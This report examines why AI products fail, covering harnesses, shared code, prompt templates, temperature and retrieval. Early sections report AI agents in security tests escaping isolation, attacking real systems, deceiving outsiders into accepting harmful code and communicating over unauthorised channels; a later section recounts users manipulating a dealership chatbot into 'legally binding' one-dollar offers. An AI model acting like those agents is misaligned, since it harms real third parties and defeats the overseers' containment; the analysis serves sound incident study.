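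How a model behaved depended on the situation as well as the model, so a ranking from one scenario may not hold in another. Anthropic gave different models the same transcripts at the moment of decision and recorded what each did next. The newer Opus 5 always declined to continue Mythos 5's attack, but almost always continued the research model's.

Anthropic found a likely contributor in Mythos 5's training. It had developed some tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and these rewarded the model for accepting that they were. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of these tasks and one without, then released the one without because staff found it more usable. Later it took a copy from midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the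 released model about 4.1. Both had the same starting point and faced the same test scenarios, so the difference is good evidence that training affected the behaviour. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

The incidents therefore depended on both the environments and the models' behavior. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Its check of recent runs inside its own isolation software supports this, because it found no model that had broken through to outside systems. But most of the harm would also have been prevented if the models had stopped at the first clear sign of a real target. An analyst could therefore hold each factor fully responsible, and the shares of blame would add up to more than 100%.

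Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic used AI models to grade many of the results. Anthropic's change of mind is more credible because blaming a supplier would have served its interests, though the same tests also let it present its newer models as safer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was still investigating the incidents in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

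### Seven models in the same British test

Irregular's figures can't show whether some models are more prone to this behaviour than others. The firm says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but doesn't give the number of runs for each model. If one developer's model ran ten times as often as another's, it could have ten times as many incidents even if both were equally prone to the behaviour.

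The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the numbers needed for such a comparison. From July 25 to 28, its agents attempted capture-the-flag exercises on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive people outside the test into accepting harmful code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

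Mythos 5 took 17 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Counting actions overstates the evidence because most of them belonged to one long sequence by a single agent, and runs are a better unit. Both of Sol's actions occurred in one run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
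| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Both models ran in broadly the same environment, so the gap suggests that the models themselves differ.

The runs were not fully independent, however. One agent left messages and accounts in public that later agents found and used. Sol reused access that another laboratory's agent had left exposed, so its only affected run depended partly on an earlier one. AISI also found that some runs had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs, the faulty instructions would explain part of the gap. They can't explain all the misbehaviour, because some agents broke the rules even with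 correct instructions.

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose so that agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the wider internet. A model can therefore act against real targets even when its internet access is intentional and its instructions don't deny that access. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were acting against real targets.

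Commentators disagreed about what to blame. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" once AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, treated them as an example of what he calls "genie behavior". Willison's account explains why the attacks were possible, but both conditions also applied to the models that made none. Schneier's does not explain why the model that attacked in nine runs did not attack in 34 others.

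### The Hugging Face breach

The breach that prompted Anthropic's search does not fit the supplier explanation. It arose in OpenAI's internal tests, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, so the cause was not a connection left open by mistake. The models also communicated through unauthorised channels, whereas each of Anthropic's incidents involved one model working alone.

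OpenAI's environment was sealed but still had weaknesses that let the models out. Repairing Irregular's environment would not have prevented that breach. The claim that an open connection was necessary therefore holds for the incidents at Irregular, but not for every case in which a model reaches outside systems.

Anthropic tried to reproduce a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in a simulation. None of its eight released models attacked in any run. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs. The environment was the same for all of them, so the difference came from training. A similar cause is plausible at OpenAI, but this test doesn't establish it, because Anthropic made the attack easy and tested only its own models.

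The two kinds of failure are easy to treat as one in public debate. METR's president appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on September 30 at a hearing titled "Rogue AI", and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers both the Hugging Face breach and patterns across the industry. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary for security professionals, argues against treating a supplier's misconfiguration and an escape from an isolated test as the same problem. The distinction affects the remedy, since a developer can check a supplier's network settings before a test but needs stronger isolation to contain a model that looks for ways out.

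### Disputes over Irregular's postmortem

Irregular says the incidents reveal nothing particularly notable about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real website lacked common protections and most advanced models could break into it easily. That is a fair argument about capability, but it doesn't address whether a model will continue after seeing evidence that its target is real, which is where Anthropic found differences.

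Martin noticed a similar conflict in August. Irregular's spokesperson had stressed that the incidents involved no sophisticated action, while Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as going to "extensive lengths". The SC Media commentary is favorable to Irregular's response but raises the question of whether a testing firm can tell each customer which of its past runs used a faulty configuration. Records of those runs would also show how often each model ran with the connection open and did nothing wrong.

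Some press coverage did not reflect Anthropic's change of view. The day after Anthropic's September assessment, Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. That is correct about how the models reached the internet, but the assessment was mainly about what they did there.

In the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* classifies the case as an "AI Incident" and attributes it to both the models and their test environments, saying that misconfigured environments caused the models to malfunction. An AI program wrote that explanation, and the OECD states that the monitor does not represent its official views. The classification depends on whether an AI system played a part in actual harm, so it would be the same whether the model, the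 environment or both were at fault. The entry's summary names Anthropic but not Irregular, the only name that links this case to those of OpenAI, Meta and Google.

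## Faults spread by common frameworks and copied code

The four developers in the Irregular case shared a supplier. Companies with no common supplier may still run the same code, because anyone can install or copy much of the software that surrounds a model. A fault in that code can affect every product that contains it, regardless of the product's model.

### What an orchestration framework does

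An orchestration framework gives a deployer ready-made parts for its harness. Suppose a bank has built an assistant with one, and a customer asks it to cancel a monthly payment to a gym. The framework then works through these steps:

1. It assembles the prompt from the bank's instructions, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and a description of each tool the model may use. Some of the wording may be the framework's own default.
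2. It sends the prompt to the model and waits for the reply.
3. It parses the reply, which means working out whether the text is an answer for the customer or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the customer's payments.
4. It runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
5. If something fails, it tries again, passes the error to the model or stops.
6. It stores what it will need later, and shortens the conversation if it grows too long for the model.

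The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's work in much the same way, but also includes enforcing permissions and budgets.

Customers see only the final output, so a fault at almost any step can look like a bad model. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from users' reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The examples below concern two coding assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI.

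| Step | What the harness did | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the prompt | Gave a helper agent the main agent's whole conversation, followed by a note about its own task | The helper ignored its task and tried to start more helpers |
| Calling the model | Received an empty reply and silently dropped the user's latest message | The assistant ignored the user |
| Running a tool | Passed a message to the command line in a form that lost part of the text | The assistant wrote an incomplete message |
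| Keeping memory | Shortened a long conversation and left out the edits already made | The assistant forgot its work and drew up a new plan |

Parsing faults are easier to recognise as software problems because they often stop the program, but the error message can still mislead. In the most discussed report in the collection, the framework LangChain stopped with the error "Could not parse LLM output", which could suggest that the fault lay in the language model.

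Companies don't have to disclose which free libraries they use, so it is hard to know how many products share a framework. The number of reports users file is a rough guide. According to Chen and colleagues, by April 2026 users had filed 9,314 reports on LangChain's GitHub page and 1,874 on the page for CrewAI, another framework. LangChain probably has more users, but not necessarily five times as many, because the number of reports also rises with a project's age and its number of faults.

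### Unsafe code in six serving systems

The software that serves a large model may use several processes or machines that exchange messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a flaw in six such systems, which accepted messages without checking the sender and read them in a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. An attacker who could reach the connection might therefore run their own program on the server.

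The six were Meta's Llama Stack, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve, and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Their maintainers worked for different organisations, but Oligo found copied code that explained the shared mistake. The vulnerable file in SGLang opened with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang.

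Copying may not explain all six. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to the flaw in Meta's software. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, in 2024, but the order of discovery doesn't establish who copied whom, and the specific cases of copying that the article names involve only SGLang and Modular. Meta's code used a convenience function from a common messaging library, whose documentation, Oligo says, rarely warns of the danger. Programmers using that function could have independently written much the same unsafe code. Whether the code was copied or written independently, the coupling factor lies outside the model.

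Official records describe narrower flaws than Oligo's summary might suggest:

- GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, covers versions of Llama Stack from before a revision of October 2024. Meta replaced the unsafe format.
- NVD's *CVE-2025-30165*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, limits vLLM's flaw to an older engine in systems that spread a model over several machines. Oligo counts the flaw as fixed because a safe engine had become the default. In fact the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine, and advised anyone still using it this way to secure their network.
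- GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) covers all versions of TensorRT-LLM before 0.18.2, but an attacker would need local access to the server.
- NVD's *CVE-2025-60455* covers Modular's software before version 25.6, specifically when an experimental feature is on.

The problem lasted longest in SGLang, whose maintainers acknowledged Oligo's findings but only partly fixed it. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported the same unsafe format in two more parts of SGLang. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. On July 30 CERT/CC wrote that the maintainers were replacing the format throughout, but that a setting that allowed it was still on by default.

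Many organisations may have inherited the problem. According to Oligo, SGLang's GitHub page lists xAI, LinkedIn, Cursor, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS among its adopters. The list is the best available indication of how widely SGLang is used, but it doesn't show which of their products use SGLang, or whether those products use the vulnerable parts. It may also understate how many organisations are affected, because cloud companies serve many customers. Oligo, which sells security software, demonstrated an attack on two of the six systems but describes no real attack that used the flaw.

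SGLang's unsafe code would be the same whether it served a Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral or other supported model. Someone who heard only that several companies running Qwen had been broken into could easily suspect Qwen, but switching to Mistral on the same server would leave the flaw in place.

### The flaw in LangChain's core library

Products built with LangChain install its core library, so they receive the library's faults even if their developers copy no code. On December 4, 2025, security researcher Yarden Porat reported a flaw in the library with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to Security Affairs' *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure*.

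The fault was in the functions that turn a program's data into a form it can store and load again. LangChain adds an internal label to its own objects so that it can identify them later. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68664*, the functions did not guard against the same label appearing in user-controlled data. When the product loaded such data, LangChain treated it as one of its own objects. The title of GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the main danger as the extraction of secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

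The flaw affected versions before 0.3.81, and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. A product was at risk only if it used one of those versions and passed an outsider's data through the faulty functions. The risk did not depend on using a particular model. If several products on model M had leaked secrets this way, a list of their installed libraries would have explained the pattern better than any test of M.

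The repair was also simpler than for the copied serving code. LangChain's maintainers corrected the library once, and each deployer could then install the new version. But when vLLM moved to a safer engine, SGLang's file, which was adapted from vLLM's code, did not change with it, and a search for products that use vLLM would not have found that file.

### Failures on users' own machines

The study of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen by Yu and colleagues suggests how far shared software can account for ordinary failures as well as security flaws. They started with 5,302 reports from before April 23, 2025 on the three model families' official GitHub pages. A keyword search and two rounds of reading left 705 confirmed failures, of which 449 concerned Qwen, 170 Llama and 86 DeepSeek. Two people independently labelled each failure's symptom and cause, and they rarely disagreed.

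Besides faults in the environment and in users' configuration, the causes were software defects (14.3%), faults in data and input (11.8%) and unknown causes (2.8%). Most of the data faults involved numerical precision, especially in quantization, which stores a model's weights as less precise numbers so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

Yu and colleagues loosely call the root causes "identical" across the three families. Environment and configuration faults together caused most failures in each one (74% for Llama, 73% for Qwen and 58% for DeepSeek). DeepSeek's lower share is probably a real difference, because chance could shift a figure based on 86 reports by about ten points either way, which is less than the gap. The mix also changed within the Llama family, where configuration faults fell from 27.1% of reports about Llama 2 to 11.8% for Llama 3, perhaps because the newer model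 was easier to set up. So a developer can influence how often its users make mistakes, even when the weights have no defect.

Some of the software faults would have been very hard to tell from a bad model. Users reported 94 cases of meaningless text and 46 of endless repetition. Of the 239 cases in which the software ran but behaved wrongly, 41 came from the tokenizer, the code that converts text into the units a model processes and back. Tokenizer faults usually involved the special markers that structure a conversation. In one case, an updated tokenizer no longer worked with vLLM and produced malformed output. Everyone who ran that combination could have seen the same problem and concluded that the new model was worse.

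These results may not apply to products that call a hosted model. A deployer that rents access doesn't install drivers, divide the model among chips or choose how to compress its weights. The provider does that work and can catch many mistakes before customers see them. When it misses one, as Anthropic did in 2025, customers of many unrelated products may see the same failure. Deployers control their own prompts, parsing, tools and memory, but the sample covers these poorly because its reports were filed on the models' GitHub pages.

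Yu and colleagues argue that their findings are relevant to closed models because those models have similar architectures and run on similar software. These similarities are a good reason to expect providers of closed models to encounter some of the same faults. They don't show how often the providers' customers encounter them, and the sample includes no failures of closed models.

### When one reply meets one parser

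Evidence from frameworks and coding assistants is closer to what deployers of hosted models control. Chen and colleagues collected 32,373 reports about LangChain, CrewAI, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and kept the 3,037 that described a bug, involved a call to a model and had drawn enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read these and found 255 (8.4%) in which the failure depended on a specific reply from the model and the harness had handled that reply badly.

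The other 2,782 failures, such as network problems, did not require a specific reply from the model. This suggests that most faults in this layer have little to do with the model. It doesn't show that the same is true of AI products in general, because people use these pages to report trouble with the harness. Among the 255 failures that did require a specific reply, the most common symptom was a plausible but wrong result with no error message, which occurred in 108 cases. Users may overlook many failures of that kind, so 8.4% could be too low.

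When a model called a real tool with an input the harness couldn't handle, the resulting failures differed between harnesses. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such cases ended in a crash. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model and let it try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops. CrewAI showed the user a raw programming error in five of seven cases. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to how each harness handles tools. This is plausible, but users also ran different models, and nobody swapped the models while keeping the harness fixed.

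Format mismatches are a clearer example of an interaction. LangChain's most discussed failure arose when a user connected Google's model Flan-T5-XL to a parser that expected lines with labels such as "Thought:" and "Action:". The model replied in conversational text. That reply might have been fine in a plain chatbot, and the parser could have read the output of a model that used the labels. LangChain and CrewAI, which work with many companies' models, accounted for 39 of the 49 format mismatches. Codex and Gemini-CLI accounted for the other ten, even though they had about twice as many of the 255 total failures as LangChain and CrewAI. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI and Google design their harnesses and models around similar formats.

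Changing either the harness or the model can often fix a failure, so users and developers argued about which to change. One user complained that Codex had overwritten changes to a file, and proposed that the harness check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Developers accepted a repair to the harness in 62 of the 255 reports and attributed the failure to the model in 39. In 116 they joined the discussion without settling on what to repair. They were most likely to blame the model when it had ignored instructions, which they did in 22 of 67 reports. When the problem was a tool's input or the format of a reply, they repaired the harness in 40 of 111 reports and blamed the model in ten. These decisions depended on what was practical to change as well as what caused the failure.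 OpenAI makes both Codex and its usual model, whereas LangChain's maintainers can't retrain the models their users choose.

### Replacing the model with a stub

An analyst can test the harness by replacing the model with a stub, a small program that returns fixed text regardless of input. A failure that persists can occur without the model, while one that vanishes involves the model or its pairing with the harness. LangChain's storage flaw would persist, because the faulty functions would wrongly treat the same user data as an internal object with any model or none.

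The test's result depends on which fixed text the stub returns. Suppose the bank's assistant displays a programming error instead of an answer. The analyst first has the stub return a simple, correctly formatted answer, and the error disappears. The analyst then has it return the exact reply that the model gave before the original failure. If the error comes back, the harness is producing it from that reply, and the analyst must still decide whether the reply was acceptable. Chen and colleagues recommend preserving or imitating the replies that trigger failures so that developers can check a repair without waiting for the model to produce the same reply again.

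Two of their cases show why the second run is necessary. In CrewAI, a model tried to ask a coworker a question but left out the coworker's name. The harness didn't catch the mistake and passed the incomplete request to the tool, which failed. In Codex, a model ran an ordinary command that took too long. The harness stopped the main process but kept waiting for another process that the command had started, so the assistant appeared to be working indefinitely. A stub that returned only a friendly sentence would have prevented both failures, even though in the Codex case the model's action was valid and only the harness needed repair.

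A failure that vanishes when a stub replaces the model is weaker evidence than one that persists. If the assistant quotes a wrong fee, a stub that always returns the right one will remove the error even if retrieval had supplied last year's price list. The stub also replaces the servers that run the model, so it removes their faults too. The analyst should also record what the stub receives. When Codex shortened a conversation and dropped the earlier edits, that record would have shown that they were missing from the model's input. Some harnesses have a model write the shortened version, in which case the analyst must keep the original summary rather than let the stub write a new one.

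The bare-model control instead keeps the model and removes the harness. In the table below, the stub returns an acceptable reply, and the bare model receives the user's question with the correct documents and the same settings.

| Harness with a stub | Bare model | Most likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | The harness |
| Works | Fails | The model or its servers |
| Works | Works | The pairing, or what the harness gave the model |
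| Fails | Fails | Either side is enough |

The bare-model control needs many runs because a model's replies vary, but a single run with a stub may be enough to reveal a simple harness fault. Access is often a bigger obstacle than the number of runs. A deployer can replace the model in its own product, and anyone can replace it in an open-source framework, but a customer of a closed product usually can't.

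## Copied prompt templates and default temperature

Besides sharing code, many deployers copy the model's instructions from the same source, and many leave the temperature at its default or set it by the same rule of thumb. A case from 2023 shows how shared instructions can make failures at separate businesses look like independent evidence of a model defect.

### The car dealers' chatbot

One weekend in December 2023, a software engineer was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer. He noticed that the chat window was "powered by ChatGPT" and got the chatbot to write a computer program. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how his screenshots spread and others joined in. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, told the chatbot to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. It then accepted one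 dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe with a list price of $58,195, VentureBeat reported. Another user pretended to be a manager and talked the price of a smaller car down from $18,633 to $17,300, according to The Decoder.

The chatbot came from Fullpath, a company that sells marketing software to car dealers. Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar* explains that a dealer only had to paste Fullpath's code into its website to install the chatbot. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers used it. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* found what appeared to be the same chatbot at a Ford dealer. General Motors said that dealers had signed up for it individually.

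The dealers shared Fullpath's instructions and software as well as GPT-4, so their failures were evidence about one set-up. Counting each dealer as an independent case would make the model look like the only thing they had in common. Several hundred dealers were at risk, but VentureBeat doesn't say how many had trouble. It mentions similar incidents at other dealers with the same chatbot but names only Watsonville.

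Fullpath took the Watsonville chatbot offline and released an update that identified and banned pranksters. A ban stops a persistent user, but it doesn't by itself change how the chatbot answers a first request. About a day after the screenshots spread, The Autopian found that the chatbot on other dealers' sites refused questions unrelated to cars. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot* reports that one of them also refused to sell an electric Blazer for a dollar.

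Those refusals are weak evidence of a repair, because the chatbot had refused most such requests before. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) reported 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things and claimed that 99% had failed, which would mean about 30 succeeded. At that rate, someone who made ten attempts on the unrepaired chatbot would have had a 90% chance of seeing ten refusals (0.99^10). The 99% is the vendor's own figure, although Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused.

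Gizmodo's reporter had more success with the chatbot at Quirk Chevrolet in Massachusetts. It discussed Harry Potter and espionage before blocking him. The article doesn't name the chatbot's vendor, but Fullpath is more likely than another company because the block resembles the ban Fullpath had described. In that case, the update may have added a ban without stopping the off-topic answers. If the vendor was another company, the weakness extended beyond Fullpath's set-up.

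The model probably contributed too, since it followed a customer's instruction to call everything a binding offer. Running Fullpath's instructions on a different model would have shown how much the model contributed, but nobody published such a test. In September 2026 Fullpath was still selling the chatbot, now with settings that let each dealer decide how the chatbot handles price questions.

### How much prompt text products share

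Fullpath's customers received ready-made instructions. Other deployers write or copy a prompt template, which is a fixed text with gaps that the program fills for each request. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) used a language model to label the parts of 2,163 templates from open-source applications. The invented examples below are for a bank's chatbot.

| Part of the template | Example | Share of templates |
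|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Answer the customer's question" | 86.7% |
| Context | The bank's list of fees | 56.2% |
| Output format or style | "Reply in two sentences" | 39.7% |
| Constraints | "Do not discuss other banks" | 35.7% |
| Role | "You are a bank assistant" | 28.4% |
| Workflow | "First find the account type, then the fee" | 27.5% |
| Examples | A sample question with its answer | 19.9% |

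Two templates can have the same parts without sharing a sentence, so these figures don't measure copying. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) looked for exact duplicates among 24,800 prompts in 92 public collections and projects. It found that 10.1% were duplicates, but most repeated a prompt within the same project. Only 661, or 2.7% of the total, were duplicates across projects.

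That low figure is weak evidence about products, because Li and colleagues left out projects that contained program code, and most of what remained were collections that people copy from. One well-known collection, Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, already offered more than 160 templates when *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models* (2023) described it. A search for exact duplicates also misses a template in which someone has changed the company's name.

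*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examines material closer to working software, the files in which programmers write standing instructions for the code editor Cursor. Programmers often reused rules from existing documentation, coding standards and best practices, and several public collections offer ready-made templates for such files. An analyst has to compare the files themselves to find out whether particular products share a few lines or a whole file.

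Even popular instructions are far from universal. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files for several coding agents, found that the most common specific subject was checking the work before declaring it done, which appears in 49.7% of projects.

Surveys of public code can miss the most uniform kind of sharing, which is when products use the same prompt built into a framework. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) gathered 57,640 prompts by searching public code for two places where developers commonly write them, one of which is LangChain's template function. Developers who rely on a framework's built-in prompt don't write one there, so the search finds nothing in their product's code. To find a shared default, an analyst has to record the full text that each product sends to the model.

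### One instruction and the same kind of error

Suppose a bank, a clinic and a hotel use the same model and copy the same customer-service template, which includes the line "Always give a helpful answer and never say that you don't know". When customers ask about something the company's documents don't cover, the model has to guess. It invents a fee for the bank, an opening hour for the clinic and a parking rule for the hotel. All three companies conclude that the model makes things up, but if they switch models and keep the template, the new model receives the same instruction.

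Many templates contain the opposite instruction. Mao and colleagues found that 46% of constraints exclude something, and one recurring example is "just say that you don't know, don't try to make up an answer". They regard such lines as protection against made-up answers but did not measure how well they work.

Mao and colleagues did test a different exclusion. Many products need the model to reply in JSON, a structured format that a program can read, and the program may fail if the model adds a friendly sentence around it. They ran 15 prompts on two models, with and without a line that forbade any other text. With the line, all 15 replies from each model were clean JSON, up from 6 for Llama 3 70B and 13 for GPT-4o.

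This small crossed test shows how analysts could disagree about the cause of a shared failure. If several companies used Llama and left out the line, 60% of their replies would contain extra text. One analyst could add the line and conclude that the template caused the problem, while another could switch to GPT-4o, see the rate fall to 13%, and conclude that Llama did. Leaving out the line made extra text more common on both models, but the effect was much larger on Llama. With only 15 prompts, the exact percentages are uncertain.

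### Templates that outlive their model

A template that suited an earlier model can also make a newer one perform worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic made the cut for its Fable 5 models. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that these models do better with a smaller system prompt and that examples tend to constrain them. By his account, early models needed short prompts with many examples and prohibitions, prompts grew longer as models got better at understanding them, and they have now become shorter again.

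If Shihipar is right, a deployer who moves to Fable 5 but keeps an older template may get narrower answers than the model could give. Many deployers upgrade soon after a release, so their complaints would arrive together and make the new model look worse. Conversely, copying the new, shorter template could worsen results on an older model that still needs the examples. This would be an interaction, because the effect of each template would depend on the model. Shihipar's account includes no scores from before and after the cut, so the size of the effect is unknown, although the length limits in Claude Code had already shown that an added line can lower a model's results.

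Developers tend to leave old instructions in their prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) analyzed 1,262 prompt changes in 243 projects and found that developers added or modified text more often than they removed it. They also documented the changes poorly, so someone who later edits the prompt may not know why a line is there or whether it is safe to delete.

The role line is a likely example. Telling the model who it should be was one of the first well-known prompting techniques, and model developers recommended it. It still accounts for over 45% of the uses of prompting techniques that Basmov and colleagues counted, although they cite research that found it has limited effect on more recent models. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends retesting prompts whenever the model changes and recording which model versions each prompt is compatible with. With such records, an analyst could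 quickly see that three failing products all use a template from two models ago.

### How temperature changes the choice of words

To choose the next word, a model first gives every candidate a score. (Strictly, the candidates are tokens, which may be parts of words.) A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, pᵢ is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all candidate words. Suppose the bank's chatbot has written "Closing the account early costs" and there are only three candidates for the next word.

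| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 0.2 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| twenty | 2 | 99.3% | 66.5% |
| thirty | 1 | 0.7% | 24.5% |
| forty | 0 | under 0.01% | 9.0% |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities, so the model nearly always picks the top word. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring word instead.

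Lowering the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks candidate words. It makes the model pick its top-ranked word more often, which helps only when that word is correct. If the fee is twenty pounds, lowering T from 1 to 0.2 cuts the error rate from 33.5% to 0.7%. If the fee is thirty pounds, the same change raises the error rate from 75.5% to 99.3%.

### Experiments on temperature, accuracy and invention

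Prompting guides usually recommend low temperatures for factual work, but they rarely cite evidence, as *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Deployers who read similar guides may therefore choose similar settings without testing them.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest experiment described here. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, generated documents from a database of made-up facts so a program could mark every answer. Some questions were about people or things that were not in the documents, so any specific answer to them was invented. The experiment covered 35 openly released models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting.

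Temperature 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware (60%). It gave the lowest rate of invention in 42 (47%), from which Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce invention for most models. That conclusion is doubtful because the count compares temperature 0 with three higher temperatures combined. If temperature made no difference, temperature 0 would have the lowest rate in only about a quarter of combinations by chance, so the 47% is, if anything, evidence in its favour.

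The differences were small. With the shortest set of documents, a typical model's overall accuracy varied by about two percentage points between its best and worst temperature, and the most sensitive model's by almost nine, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. For one model, DeepSeek V3.1, the servers mattered more than the temperature. At temperature 0, it invented answers to 14.4% of the trick questions on one type of hardware and 6.4% on another. Roig suspects a different version of the serving software caused this.

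Temperature had a much larger effect on whether the model finished its answer. With long documents, some models repeated themselves or kept writing until they hit the length limit. In the most extreme case, this happened 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. A deployer who followed the usual advice would have made this failure more likely.

Smaller experiments give a similar picture, with more harm at high temperatures:

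- *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B describe molecules at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The descriptions became less factual as the temperature rose, but accuracy on the task that used them varied by less than three points.
- *HalluDial* (2024) found that the rate of invention in conversations stayed low and stable at low temperatures, then rose sharply.
- *Beyond Labels* (2024) tested specially trained versions of two small models at up to 1.9, well above Roig's range. Accuracy generally fell as the temperature rose, and both models did best at 0.1.

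### When a common practice can mislead

A practice is a confounder only if it is more common among the products on one model and also changes how often products fail. Suppose that 90% of the products on model M follow practice F, compared with 10% of the products on other models, and that F raises the failure rate from 5% to 20% on every model. M's products then fail 18.5% of the time (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5%) and the others 6.5%, so M looks 12 percentage points worse even though it has no defect.

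The 12-point gap is F's effect on the failure rate (15 points) multiplied by the difference in how common F is (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). If F has no effect on failures, the gap is zero, however many of M's deployers follow it. The gap is also zero if every product on every model follows F. F can then still be the common cause of the failures, but it can't explain why M's products fail more often than others.

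The same multiplication limits how much temperature can explain. Even if all of M's deployers had chosen the worst temperature in the range Roig tested and everyone else the best, the typical gap in accuracy would be about two points. If M's products gave wrong answers 25% of the time and the others 5%, most of the difference would need another explanation. The limit is higher for an unusually sensitive model or a temperature well above 1. It is also much higher when the failure is an answer that never ends, so if several products that handle long documents share that failure, the analyst should check whether they all run at temperature 0. Deployers can set the temperature of the openly released models that Roig tested. If a developer fixes the temperature of a hosted model, it isn't a choice that deployers share, and the developer would have to change it.

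Whether prompt templates could account for a large gap between models depends on the line. The role line is very common, but if it has little effect on recent models, it can't account for much of a gap between them. Leaving out an instruction to return only JSON changed the result by 60 points on one model and 13 on another, so it could account for a large gap even if only some deployers had left it out. A line that forbids the model to admit ignorance could plausibly have a large effect too, but no one has measured its effect or how many products contain it. An analyst who finds it in several failing products can delete it, rerun each failed question many times, and count how many invented answers remain.

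## Legal research tools built on the same retrieval design

Retrieved documents, like a line in a template, can push a model to answer when it should decline. Most products that answer from documents retrieve them in much the same way, so this shared practice could make separate companies' products fail alike. Legal research is a good test case because rival vendors sell tools with the same basic design, and Stanford researchers have checked the tools' answers by hand.

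### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool how long a dismissed employee in a certain state has to sue. The tool reaches its answer in five steps, two of which the vendor completes in advance:

1. The vendor splits its documents into passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When the question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and picks the few passages whose vectors are closest.
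4. The software places those passages in the prompt with the question, and leaves some out if there isn't enough room.
5. The model writes an answer from them.

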